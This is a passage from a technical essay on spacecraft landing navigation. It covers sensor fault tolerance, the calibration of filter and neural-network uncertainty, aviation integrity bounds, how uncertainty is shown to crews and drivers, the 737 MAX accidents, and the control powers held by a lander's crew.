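Robert Kelso, a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of a commercial lunar lander, argues for settling such questions much earlier. In *Landing is only the beginning*, Kelso (2026) wants designers to consider the loss of each sensor at each critical stage of the descent and ask whether the lander could recognise the failure, switch to another source and still land safely. Counting spares is not enough, because common-cause failures can disable a sensor and its spares together. Some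 other instrument must be able to supply the missing information at that moment.

Kelso would make tolerance of any single fault a basic goal for critical landing functions, in keeping with the risk a mission accepts. This recommendation is based on experience and hasn't been tested, but the loss of Resilience fits it well. A cheap cargo lander may not justify the extra instruments, but a crewed one probably would.

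Even a well-equipped lander may lose several sensors at once near the ground, because its exhaust raises dust that can spoil optical measurements over the last tens of metres. Kelso expects landers to rely increasingly there on inertial data, whose error keeps growing. If dust blocks the altimeter at 30 m and the lander descends at 1 m/s, an error of 0.1 m/s in its estimated speed will make its height estimate wrong by 3 m at touchdown. Designers can allow for this, for example by keeping the descent slow enough for the legs to absorb the impact and cutting the engine only when the legs register contact.

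## What a confidence figure means and when it is right

The crew of the example lander should land, abort or spend time on another check depending on how sure they can be of the lander's height. If a screen shows "95 percent" beside the height, that figure could describe any of the quantities below, which can differ widely at the same moment.

| Quantity | In the example lander |
|---|---|
| Precision of a sensor | Altimeter readings scatter by about 10 m |
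| Expected error of the estimate | The state estimate is typically off by about 100 m |
| Chance that a fault is present | From 25 to over 99.9 percent for the altimeter, depending on the designer's assumptions |
| Chance that the planned action will succeed | 95 percent for landing by the lower height with the smaller fuel reserve |

An altimeter stuck on one reading has no scatter, so it looks perfect when judged by scatter alone. Published precision figures can also leave out the worst errors. The crater detector in *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) had an average error of 0.82 pixels over 80,293 matches. But a detection counted as a match only if it lay within 2 pixels of a catalogued crater, so the average excluded larger errors.

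An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a successful action, since a lander can have an exact height estimate and still lack the thrust to stop. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) makes this distinction for docking a refuelling probe in flight, setting one margin for error in the estimated distance and separate margins for the aircraft's position and control commands.

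### How the stated error can shrink while the true error grows

A Kalman filter's variance reflects only the errors its designers specified. If they assumed independent noise but the sensor drifts, the variance shrinks with every reading while the estimate becomes less accurate.

Suppose the example lander's estimate starts out correct, with a stated standard error of 100 m. The altimeter then supplies one reading a second, and a fault adds another metre of error each time. For simplicity, assume the software knows the speed of descent exactly. After 50 readings, the stated standard error has fallen to 1.4 m, but the estimate is wrong by about 25 m. The latest reading is 50 m off, yet it differs from the estimate by only about 25 m, which is still inside a gate of three standard errors.

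In *Innovation*, an article on drone navigation, Layh and Gebre-Egziabher (2015) point out that disconnecting a sensor that has given bad readings doesn't undo their effect. The software also has to raise its stated uncertainty, or it will keep reporting the confidence it gained from those readings.

### Testing calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If software reports a standard error of 100 m for its height estimate in each of 1,000 simulated landings, about 680 of the estimates should be within 100 m of the true height and about 950 within 200 m. If only 400 are within 100 m, the software is overconfident.

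When the stated standard error varies, engineers divide each squared error by the squared standard error stated at that moment, and the results should average 1. The gate uses a similar score based on the distance from a sensor reading, but a calibration test uses the distance from the truth, so engineers can run it only in simulations or on test ranges where they know the truth. Over 50 independent runs, the average for a single quantity typically differs from 1 by about 0.2 by chance, so an average of 1.3 would prove little, while 2.8 would be clear evidence of overconfidence.

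In *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter*, Francesch Huc and D'Amico (2026) ran this test on software that tracks an unfamiliar spacecraft with one camera. They simulated 50 flights around each of 11 spacecraft that the software's neural network was not trained on. With one spacecraft excluded, the median score was 2.8 for attitude and 2.1 for the relative orbit, so the actual errors were roughly 1.7 and 1.4 times the stated ones. For rotation rate the score was 0.06, so the stated errors were about four times too large.

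The overconfidence arose because errors in successive images resemble one another, but the filter treats them as independent. To compensate, Francesch Huc and D'Amico raised the orbit variance by 0.6 percent at every step. Without this correction, the orbit score rose to 6.6 but the median orbit error stayed at 0.9 percent of the distance to the target, so a test of typical accuracy would have missed the problem.

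Conversely, a filter can be fairly well calibrated but too inaccurate to use. Stopping the software from comparing new images with much older ones lowered the attitude score from 2.8 to 0.7, closer to the ideal, but raised the median attitude error from 2.5° to 10.9°.

The excluded spacecraft was SMART-1, whose dark covering reflects hardly any light. Its median attitude error was 45° and its score was 132.5, so the actual errors were more than 11 times the stated ones. An operator would have most needed a reliable uncertainty figure for this target, but the figure was less reliable here than for any other.

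Averages can hide inaccurate confidence figures. Suppose a filter's errors are twice as large as stated in shadow and half as large as stated in sunlight. If a fifth of the test runs are in shadow and the rest are in sunlight, the squared ratio of actual to stated error averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, the same as for a filter whose stated errors are accurate. Engineers therefore need to test each condition separately.

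A stated chance of a fault needs calibration as well. If the software puts the chance of a failed altimeter at 25 percent on many descents, the altimeter should have failed on about a quarter of them. Real failures are too rare for engineers to check this. They can inject faults into simulations, but they choose how often to do so, so the simulations test the software's calculation and not the failure rate it assumes.

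### Integrity in aircraft navigation

Integrity is the assurance that an error too large for safe use will trigger a warning in time. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in ESA's online guide to satellite navigation, contrasts it with accuracy. Aviation usually states accuracy as the error that a system stays within 95 percent of the time, whereas integrity requirements range from 99.999 to 99.9999999 percent. They use these terms:

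- The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate.
- The protection level is a bound calculated during the flight. The true error should exceed it no more often than the permitted risk allows.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning.
- Misleading information means that the true error exceeds the protection level but not the alert limit, while the system still declares itself usable. If the error exceeds the alert limit too, the information is hazardously misleading.

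An aircraft cannot measure its own position error in flight, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the crew must not rely on the system for that approach, even if the position is correct.

The US Federal Aviation Administration applies this method in its Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which uses ground stations to correct GPS and to bound the remaining error. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, explain that the bound must not fail on more than one approach in 10 million. This limit applies even at the worst time and place where the service is available, so a good record at one airport cannot make up for a poor one elsewhere.

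Checking only the final position is not enough. In one WAAS example, a receiver using eight satellites has a vertical protection level of 33.3 m. If it loses one satellite low in the sky, the protection level rises to 48.6 m, still within the 50 m alert limit. If the measured distance to another satellite is wrong by 25 m, the calculated height shifts by only about 4 m with all eight satellites, but by just over 50 m with seven. WAAS therefore checks the individual signals as well as the position. A spacecraft that drops one sensor can likewise become far more sensitive to an error in another.

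### A bound for the example lander

If errors follow a normal distribution, one in 10 million is larger than 5.33 standard errors. For the state estimate, that gives:

protection level = 5.33 × 100 m = 533 m

The 600 m difference between the estimate and the altimeter exceeds this bound. The estimate's bound puts the true height between 1,867 and 2,933 m, and the altimeter's, calculated the same way, puts it between 2,947 and 3,053 m. The ranges do not overlap, so if both sources refer to the same ground, at least one of the bounds is wrong.

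Suppose the landing can tolerate a height error of 300 m. Before the altimeter comes on, the protection level is 533 m, so the software should declare the estimate unfit for landing. If the filter then accepts the first altimeter reading, the standard error drops to 10 m and the protection level to 53 m, so the software declares the height usable. If the altimeter is the faulty source, that height is wrong by 594 m and the crew has hazardously misleading information.

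The simple bound fails here because it assumes errors centred on zero. As Walter and colleagues explain, a fault can move the centre of the errors while their spread stays about the same. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault shifts the state estimate by 300 m without triggering any check. To keep the risk from this fault at one in 10 million, the remaining error may exceed its allowance in only one of every 10,000 such faults. The allowance must therefore be 3.72 standard errors, or 372 m, in the direction of the shift, which makes the bound 300 + 372, or 672 m. A larger undetected fault would need a larger bound, so the protection level depends on what the fault checks can miss.

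Even without a fault, large errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts. Walter and colleagues illustrate this by mixing 2,900 simulated errors of ordinary size with 100 from a distribution twice as wide. The bulk of the mixture looks normal. But if a designer set an error bound at 5.33 times the mixture's overall standard error, the true error would exceed it about once in 5,800 cases, instead of the once in 10 million expected from a normal distribution.

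Direct testing cannot settle whether a bound this strict is right. According to GPS World, one failure in 10 million approaches of 150 seconds each is equivalent to one in 47.5 years of continuous flying. Even 30 million test landings without a failure would give only 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 10 million. Simulations can run that many landings, but they include only the errors their designers put in.

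The experts who reviewed WAAS relied instead on threat models, which list what could go wrong, how large each error could be and how likely it is. Walter and colleagues call threat models the most important lesson of the review and say WAAS originally lacked them more than anything else. A lander's threat model would have to include drift, false echoes and craters. There were also years of data on many GPS errors, but a new lander would have no such data.

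### Networks that judge position from images

A neural network can estimate a target's distance and orientation from a camera image, but engineers don't specify its errors in advance as they do for an altimeter. They usually train these networks on computer-generated images because they rarely have real pictures from orbit labelled with the target's true position. The networks' own confidence scores are poorly calibrated, and researchers have tried three kinds of method to produce better ones.

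One way to estimate uncertainty is with an ensemble. *UASTHN* (2025), which locates drones by matching thermal images to satellite maps, trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and treats the spread of their answers as uncertainty. If five networks estimate the distance to a target as 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 m, the view is probably clear. If their answers range from 60 to 140 m, something is wrong with the image or the networks.

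The spread of an ensemble's answers is a useful measure of uncertainty only if its networks make different mistakes. Networks trained on the same artificial images can have the same gap in their training and give the same wrong answer, like altimeters with a common-cause failure. There is also no guarantee of how often the true value will fall within the spread, and each extra network takes more computing power.

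### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can guarantee a minimum chance that an error stays within a stated margin. Engineers measure the network's error on images kept out of training, for which they know the right answers. With 99 such images and a target of 90 percent, they take the 90th smallest error, perhaps 4 m, and put a margin of that size around every new answer. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than 4 m.

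The argument works for any network and does not require normally distributed errors, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the images would be just as likely to occur if the new image swapped places with any calibration image. Its guarantee holds only on average over all images. A useful bound at the aviation standard of one in 10 million would require about 10 million calibration images.

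*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) extended the method to position and orientation together. A network marks known landmarks on the object, such as corners. The software draws a disc around each mark and keeps every position and orientation that would put all the landmarks inside their discs. If none fits, the software returns an empty set, which serves as a warning.

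### When flight images differ from the calibration images

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, evaluated this method on SPEED+, a public collection of spacecraft images. They trained and calibrated the network on computer-generated images, then tested it on 9,531 laboratory photographs of a model of the Tango satellite. The photographs form two sets, one lit softly to resemble sunlight reflected from the Earth and the other lit by a harsh lamp that imitates the Sun.

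The table gives the share of photographs for which the calculated set contained the true position and orientation.

| Requested | Soft light, artificial calibration | Harsh light, artificial calibration | Soft light, adapted calibration | Harsh light, adapted calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
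| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

With artificial calibration images, the guarantee failed at every level except 95 percent, so a designer who tested only that level would have missed the problem. At the 90 percent level under the harsh lamp, 15.9 percent of photographs produced an empty set, which serves as a warning, but another 18.1 percent produced a plausible set that excluded the truth, with no warning.

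For the adapted calibration, Chenni and colleagues used a second network to make the artificial images look like the photographs. This changes the lighting and texture but not the satellite's position, so the known answers still apply. Failures without a warning fell to at most 3.3 percent, but the discs became much larger. In two examples at the 90 percent level, the median radius was 86 to 111 pixels, compared with about 11 before. The discs were also overcautious, since requesting 70 percent coverage still gave about 90 percent.

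The repair is not guaranteed to work on a real flight. The second network trained on the same photographs later used to test it, though it did not see the correct answers. A mission would need representative pictures to train on beforehand, and unexpected lighting could break the match again.

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) found a larger drop in coverage when it tested a deliberately simple network on the same photographs. Margins set to contain 90 percent of orientation errors on artificial images contained only 9 to 15 percent of those under the harsh lamp in the main versions with a partly retrained image network. Restoring 90 percent coverage for one version would have required widening the margin from about 29° to 160°, which includes 78 percent of all possible orientations. The network was too inaccurate to navigate by, so the size of the drop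 is a poor guide to how better networks would perform, but both studies found overconfidence.

One version's position margin was also less reliable for distant targets. On artificial images, it contained the true position for 92.9 percent of the nearest fifth of targets and 80.9 percent of the farthest fifth. Under the harsh lamp, it did so for 58.4 percent of the nearest fifth and 0.1 percent of the farthest.

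### Detecting unfamiliar images

Software can also check whether an image resembles the training images. Bussolino, Silvestrini and Lavagna (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Visual Perception for Spacecraft Proximity Operations*, trained a network to reduce each image of the defunct satellite Envisat to 16 numbers and to place usable images close together, away from blurred, noisy or empty ones. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then assigned higher uncertainty to images far from the usable group.

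In a simulated flight, the stated uncertainty rose during heavy noise, a flare and a period when the target left the camera's view, and the navigation filter then relied more on its motion model. The flare was a useful test because the training had not included one.

The average distance error rose from 7.35 m on artificial images to 17.9 m on laboratory photographs. The stated uncertainty hardly changed, although it was wide enough to cover the larger errors. Bussolino and colleagues suggest that small errors in the camera's calibration could be responsible. Such errors can spoil a distance estimate without making the picture look unusual.

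An unfamiliar image does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. The software in *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) predicts what the camera should record during an approach and flags differences. It correctly identified whether an unexpected Dragon capsule was docked at the destination in 98 percent of 45 approaches. This shows that the software can detect a new object, but not whether the object would cause an error in the position estimate.

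Detection therefore works best alongside a measurement that doesn't depend on the camera. Some conformal methods widen their margins in flight when the margins prove too narrow, but Dolgov notes that a spacecraft in orbit has no true values to learn from. A lidar could supply close substitutes during part of an approach, and the software could use them to widen the camera's margins before the lidar drops out.

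## How to show uncertainty to operators

The crew of the example lander cannot examine the filter's calculations on the way down. They have a screen, perhaps a window, and 80 to 100 seconds before they reach the surface. A well-calibrated margin helps them only if they can find it, understand it and act on it in that time.

### What the crew has to see

| Item | In the example lander |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2,400 m above the surface |
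| Its likely error | Up to 200 m either way, 95 percent of the time |
| Sources that disagree | Altimeter 3,000 m, state estimate 2,400 m |
| What the software has discarded | Every altimeter reading so far |
| What the software will do next | Brake for the lower height |
| Time left to choose | 55 seconds at most |

The crew needs a countdown to the last moment at which they have a choice, rather than to the surface. The lander is an estimated 80 seconds from the surface, but it has to start braking within 55 seconds, and an abort may have to start sooner.

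Discarded readings are easy to leave off a display because the software no longer uses them. When ispace's first lander stopped using its rangefinder, the descent still appeared normal to the company's controllers. Showing the rejected height beside the estimated one would at least have given them a reason to question the estimate.

The crew also needs to know what the vehicle will do if they do nothing. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes software designed along these lines for ships that people supervise from shore. When something unusual appears on camera, the software alerts the operator, picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set of vetted paths and gives a brief reason. The operator can take over with a joystick at any moment. A draft code from the International Maritime Organization would require such ships to notify the operator and allow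 an immediate override.

### Numbers, bands, symbols, words, trends and alarms

A number with a margin, such as "2,400 m ± 200 m", is the most exact format, and the crew can compare it directly with the height they need. But they have to read it and know whether the margin covers 68 or 95 percent of cases. Digits that change several times a second are hard to read, so the display should round them.

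An error band shows the margin of error as a bar on a scale. Operators can spot a conflict faster from two bars that don't overlap than from two numbers. But people can mistake the end of a bar for a hard limit, even though one error in 20 falls outside a 95 percent band.

Graded symbols, such as a row of bars or a colour scale, are quicker to take in but have no units. A crew that sees three bars out of seven might know to be careful, but not whether the height could be wrong by 50 m or 500 m. Words are also imprecise. A crew member can read "altimeter probably faulty" aloud in two seconds, but one person may take "probably" to mean 55 percent and another 90 percent.

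A trend shows how a quantity has changed over time, which can help the crew find the cause of a disagreement. On the example lander, a small graph of the last twenty seconds might show whether the gap between the two heights is growing, which would suggest drift, or constant, as it would be over a crater floor.

Of these formats, only an alarm reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere. It carries very little information, so it works best when it directs the operator to a display that carries more.

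### A bad display and a better one

A bad display for the lander is easy to build, because it only has to print what a plain Kalman filter calculates. It shows "2,994 m ± 10 m" in large digits and "NAV CONFIDENCE 99%" in green. Below that is a page of 40 sensor values in small type, with the old estimate of 2,400 m among them. The same amber light comes on for a height conflict and for a warm battery. Every figure follows from the software's assumptions, and the crew would have no reason to doubt the height.

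A better display has one vertical scale with two bars on it. The altimeter's bar is short and sits at 3,000 m, while the estimate's bar runs from 2,200 to 2,600 m. A bracket between them reads "600 m apart", and the altimeter's bar is hollow to show that the software isn't using the altimeter. A small graph beside the scale shows how the gap has changed. A line of text underneath reads "Braking for 2,400 m in 55 s", with a second countdown for the abort. A tone sounds once, when the conflict has lasted long enough to rule out a stray reading. The display omits an overall confidence percentage because it would be unclear what the percentage referred to.

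Engineers would have to test this sketch with crews in a simulator before relying on it, but its main idea, keeping raw evidence in view, has some support. In simulated lunar landings, pilots were significantly better at noticing unannounced navigation failures when their display included live sensor images than when it had none. Images from a stored terrain map did not give the same advantage. Manual landings were equally accurate with all the displays, within a metre of the target, so a test of landing accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit of live images.

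### Pilots in ice and drivers in fog

The best-known experiment on live confidence displays comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and help them respond. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence, updated continually, and how that confidence had changed.

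The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. The published summary gives no effect sizes.

A pilot can't judge from an overall reliability figure how much to trust an aid in a particular case. Suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 50 percent in unfamiliar ones, and two thirds of cases are familiar. Overall, it is right 80 percent of the time. A pilot who knows only the 80 percent figure will trust the aid too little in familiar conditions and far too much in unfamiliar ones.

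The benefit disappears if the aid is wrong and the pilot follows it. In a related icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared status displays, which describe the condition of the aircraft, with command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either kind helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than they did with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. The researchers therefore preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. On the lander, the line about braking for 2,400 m carries some of the same risk, which is a good reason to keep both heights directly above it.

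Driving studies found similar benefits. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, put a schematic face on the dashboard of a simulated automated car that looked unsure when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who were shown the face had more time before a collision. They also understood better that the car could fail, yet trusted it more.

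In the same year, Helldin and colleagues tested a row of seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without them, but took control faster when they had to. The bars apparently let them judge when it was safe to look away.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues give the fullest figures in *Automation Transparency*. They had 34 people do a visual search task on a tablet while riding in a simulated automated car for 20 minutes on a motorway with varying fog. Half saw an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell from about 1,000 m to 90 m. The ride ended in thick fog with a request to take control, given 7 seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

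| Measure | With heartbeat | Without | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.77 |
| Hardest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 0.96 |
| Time to first reaction | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | Not significant |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread among people, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The drivers with the heartbeat took over more safely and smoothly, but not measurably faster. They had probably begun watching the road before the request came. In the last 40 seconds they shifted about a fifth of their attention from the tablet to the road, while the other group's attention hardly changed.

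This test favoured the display. Kunze and colleagues calculated the heartbeat directly from the fog, so it was never wrong. Each driver met only one failure, after the same sequence of fog levels, when the heartbeat was at its fastest. The study did not test what drivers would do if the car failed in clear air with the heartbeat at 50.

### More trust, or better decisions

Trust is how people feel about a system, or say they feel in a questionnaire, while reliance is how they act on its advice. Reliance is correct when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. A display can change trust or reliance without improving decisions.

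In Kunze's experiment, drivers with the heartbeat adjusted their trust appropriately, reporting less in thick fog and more in clear air, while the other drivers' ratings did not vary with visibility. But many recent results on AI advice outside vehicles are less encouraging.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared the effects of explaining an AI system's uncertainty, explaining its verdict and giving no explanation, among about 200 people. Participants' average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and the groups did not differ in how much they felt they relied on the system. Participants were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident when the system's stated certainty was high.

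People can become more confident without making better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation, though their confidence had increased. They had been told the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so many must have rejected answers they should have accepted. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42 percent.

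*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also found, in a small test with a realistic task, that the design of the display changed how confident the planners were, but that their confidence was not significantly linked to how well they did.

Confidence scores, too, can influence people's decisions without improving them. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which people predicted others' incomes. They followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but their predictions did not become more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes a result of this kind to a lack of complementary strengths, because the people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

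Suppose the lander's software reports high confidence half the time and low confidence the other half, and is right in 95 percent of the high-confidence cases and 60 percent of the low-confidence ones. A crew that always follows it will be right 77.5 percent of the time. If the crew take over the low-confidence cases and can see the ground, they might be right in 80 percent of those, which raises the total to 87.5 percent. If the landing is in darkness and they are right in only 55 percent, the total drops to 75 percent. An accurate uncertainty display can therefore help or harm, depending on what the crew can see. Designers need to identify what information the crew can get that the software lacks, and show uncertainty together with a way to resolve it.

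At least one recent result is positive. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved performance without significantly increasing trust, which is close to ideal for a safety system. But one participant was unsure whether to trust the confidence level itself, a reasonable doubt about any figure whose calibration the user can't check.

These tasks involved no vehicle and little time pressure, so they are weak evidence about how well a display would work during a landing. They are better evidence against the common practice of judging a display successful because users say it makes them more confident.

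### Daphne and spacecraft faults

The experiments closest to spaceflight concern Daphne, an AI assistant for astronauts far from Earth. It monitors a spacecraft's life support, raises an alert when a value such as the oxygen level leaves its normal range, ranks possible causes and suggests procedures.

In *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025) had 12 people deal with five faults with a virtual assistant and five without it. With the assistant, they resolved more faults in less time and with a significantly lower workload. Their understanding of the situation improved, but their overall situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would come next) did not change significantly.

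The gain in speed did not carry over to a more realistic setting. According to Texas A&M Engineering, eight crews of four each spent 45 days in NASA's HERA habitat, a sealed mock-up for long missions, and the assistant had no significant effect on how quickly they worked. The laboratory participants had been graduate students, while the crews included NASA engineers and pilots. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, partly attributes the result to the crews' greater training and experience. If he is right, such an assistant may help beginners more than astronauts. But with only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

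In another Daphne experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) compared likelihoods given in words with numerical likelihoods accompanied by detailed reasons. Participants did worse on every measure when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the numbers and detailed reasons together improved their performance most in those cases. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which of them helped. For the lander, it is therefore unclear whether "25 percent" without the supporting evidence is any better than "altimeter possibly faulty".

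In an earlier trial, reported in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned 30 people to versions of Daphne with high, medium or low accuracy. Explanations raised performance, situation awareness and trust. The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust, though ten people per version is too few to rule one out. Still, explanations would be dangerous in a cockpit if they made people trust a poor system as much as a good one.

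The Daphne assistant took over part of the diagnosis and reduced workload, whereas the heartbeat display in Kunze's car gave drivers something extra to watch and increased their effort. Drivers spent 12 percent of their time looking at it before the takeover and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air.

### The case for showing everything

A serious argument for giving operators all the data is that designers can't predict which value will matter, and a display that leaves something out passes their mistakes on to the operators. Near Bilbao, the three raw angles led the technicians to suspect frozen vanes.

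The main objection is overload. In one flight experiment, fighter pilots could no longer both take in the information and fly the aircraft once they had to handle more than about eight to ten items. A lander crew that has to search 40 values for the one that matters may run out of time.

One approach is to show information only when someone needs it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes systems that estimate whether a person is relying on the machine too much or too little and show a cue only then. In one test, such cues improved both trust and the joint performance of person and machine. This reduces monitoring, but the software has to detect when a cue is needed. Hitomi's fault protection wrongly calculated that its panels faced the Sun, so a display that waited for that check to fail would have stayed blank. For the lander, it is safer to keep both heights always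 visible and let the software control only when to add detail or sound a tone.

### False alarms

Suppose the altimeter fails on one descent in 1,000. A check catches 99 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other descents. In 100,000 descents, it gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are true. A crew told that the check is "99 percent accurate" might well take an alarm to mean a 99 percent chance of a fault and abort a good landing.

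A stricter check might catch 90 percent of the failures and raise false alarms on one healthy descent in 10,000. It would give 90 true alarms and about 10 false ones, but miss 10 failures.

Operators learn from experience which alarms to ignore. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes early hospital software that produced frequent, unspecific prompts. Staff grew tired of the prompts, overrode them and eventually abandoned the systems. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the system's stated confidence. A printed reliability figure is therefore unlikely to make operators trust an alarm that has already been false ten times.

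A common remedy is to use two levels, a loud warning from the strict check and a quiet caution from the sensitive one. The arithmetic supports this, but the caution should make no sound because it would usually be false. If every case that triggers the warning would also have triggered the caution, about 998 cautions remain, and 99 in 100 are false (only 9 are true). The caution could instead change the colour of the altimeter's bar, where a crew already comparing the heights would see it.

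Giving counts instead of percentages also reduces misreading. "Of 100 alarms like this one, 9 were real faults" is harder to misunderstand than "99 percent accurate" because it tells the crew how likely the alarm is to be real. Such a sentence belongs in training, since nobody can absorb it in the last minute before landing. The count is only as accurate as the failure rate that engineers assumed.

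Hedging every statement is risky too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a study in which hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. People rejected good answers along with bad ones.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong angle-of-attack reading from a single vane set off an automatic system called MCAS, which repeatedly moved the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had a second vane, but MCAS did not compare the two readings.

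Boeing had intended a cockpit alert to appear when the vanes disagreed. In May 2019 the company acknowledged that the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, because the display software linked the two. Most of the fleet lacked the indicator. Boeing's engineers had discovered the problem in 2017, and the company had decided that the fix could wait for a later software update.

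The pilots on the Indonesian flight received several warnings, all caused by the same bad vane. The captain's control column shook, as it does before a stall, and alerts appeared for disagreements between the airspeed readings and between the altitude readings. The message that came closest to identifying the cause was missing. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests of how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation had not included the other alerts that a failed vane would cause. The board recommended tools that help pilots see which failure matters most.

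A working alert might not have saved either flight. It would have shown the crew that the vanes differed, but not which one was wrong or that an automatic system, MCAS, was acting on its reading. Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash. Besides the display, the repair changed MCAS itself, which now compares both vanes and stays off if they differ too much.

On the example lander, the equivalent would be to show the crew that the height readings disagree and also block any irreversible action that relies on them. A busy crew has to notice, understand and respond to a message, whereas blocking the action requires none of that. The software can't simply switch itself off, though, because the lander still has to brake or abort in time.

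### Fifteen minutes before a burn on Artemis II

The timing of a warning can matter as much as its wording. The crew of Artemis II, which flew around the Moon in 2026, received a warning of a suspected cabin leak about 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Astronaut Victor Glover later said that a warning five minutes later could have changed everything (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*).

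A warning that comes five minutes earlier can double the time a crew has to investigate. As a hypothetical example, suppose the crew has to decide on a burn at least 5 minutes beforehand. A warning 15 minutes before the burn leaves 10 minutes to investigate, and a warning 10 minutes before leaves 5. Suppose also that the cabin's pressure sensor has a typical error of 0.02 kilopascals, against a normal pressure of about 101. The difference between two readings then has a typical error of about 0.03 kilopascals, and the crew could be confident of a leak only if the pressure fell by about three times that.

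A drop of that size over 10 minutes corresponds to losing about 12 percent of the cabin's air in a day, or about 24 percent if the drop takes 5 minutes. Averaging many readings would reveal smaller leaks, but a change in cabin temperature also changes the pressure and could hide or imitate a leak.

A screen that reads "NO LEAK DETECTED" after either check would be accurate but could mislead the crew, because neither check would detect a leak of 10 percent a day. Eight minutes into the longer check, the screen could instead read "No leak above 15 percent a day so far; decide within 2 minutes". This takes a little longer to read, but it shows the crew the smallest leak the check could have found by then and how long they have left to look for a smaller one.

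## Who may take control, and over what

Suppose the crew of the example lander can see that their two height estimates differ by 600 m and that the software will start braking based on the lower one in 55 seconds. Their options depend on the powers the designers gave them. "Human control" might mean a stick that steers the lander or a single abort button, and a vehicle can have either without the other. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly avoids broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" because designers automate specific tasks, so a rule has to specify the task.

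### Seven kinds of control

| Power | What a person does | In the example lander |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Steers with continuous inputs | Sets tilt and thrust by hand |
| Retargeting | Picks a new landing point and lets the software fly there | Moves the target away from a boulder |
| Approval | Allows a step that would otherwise not happen | Permits the descent to begin |
| Veto | Stops a step that would otherwise happen | Blocks an automatic abort |
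| Abort | Starts an escape that designers prepared in advance | Climbs back to orbit |
| Switching off | Removes an automatic function | Disconnects the automatic guidance |
| Ground command | Uses one of these powers by radio | Orders an abort from Earth |

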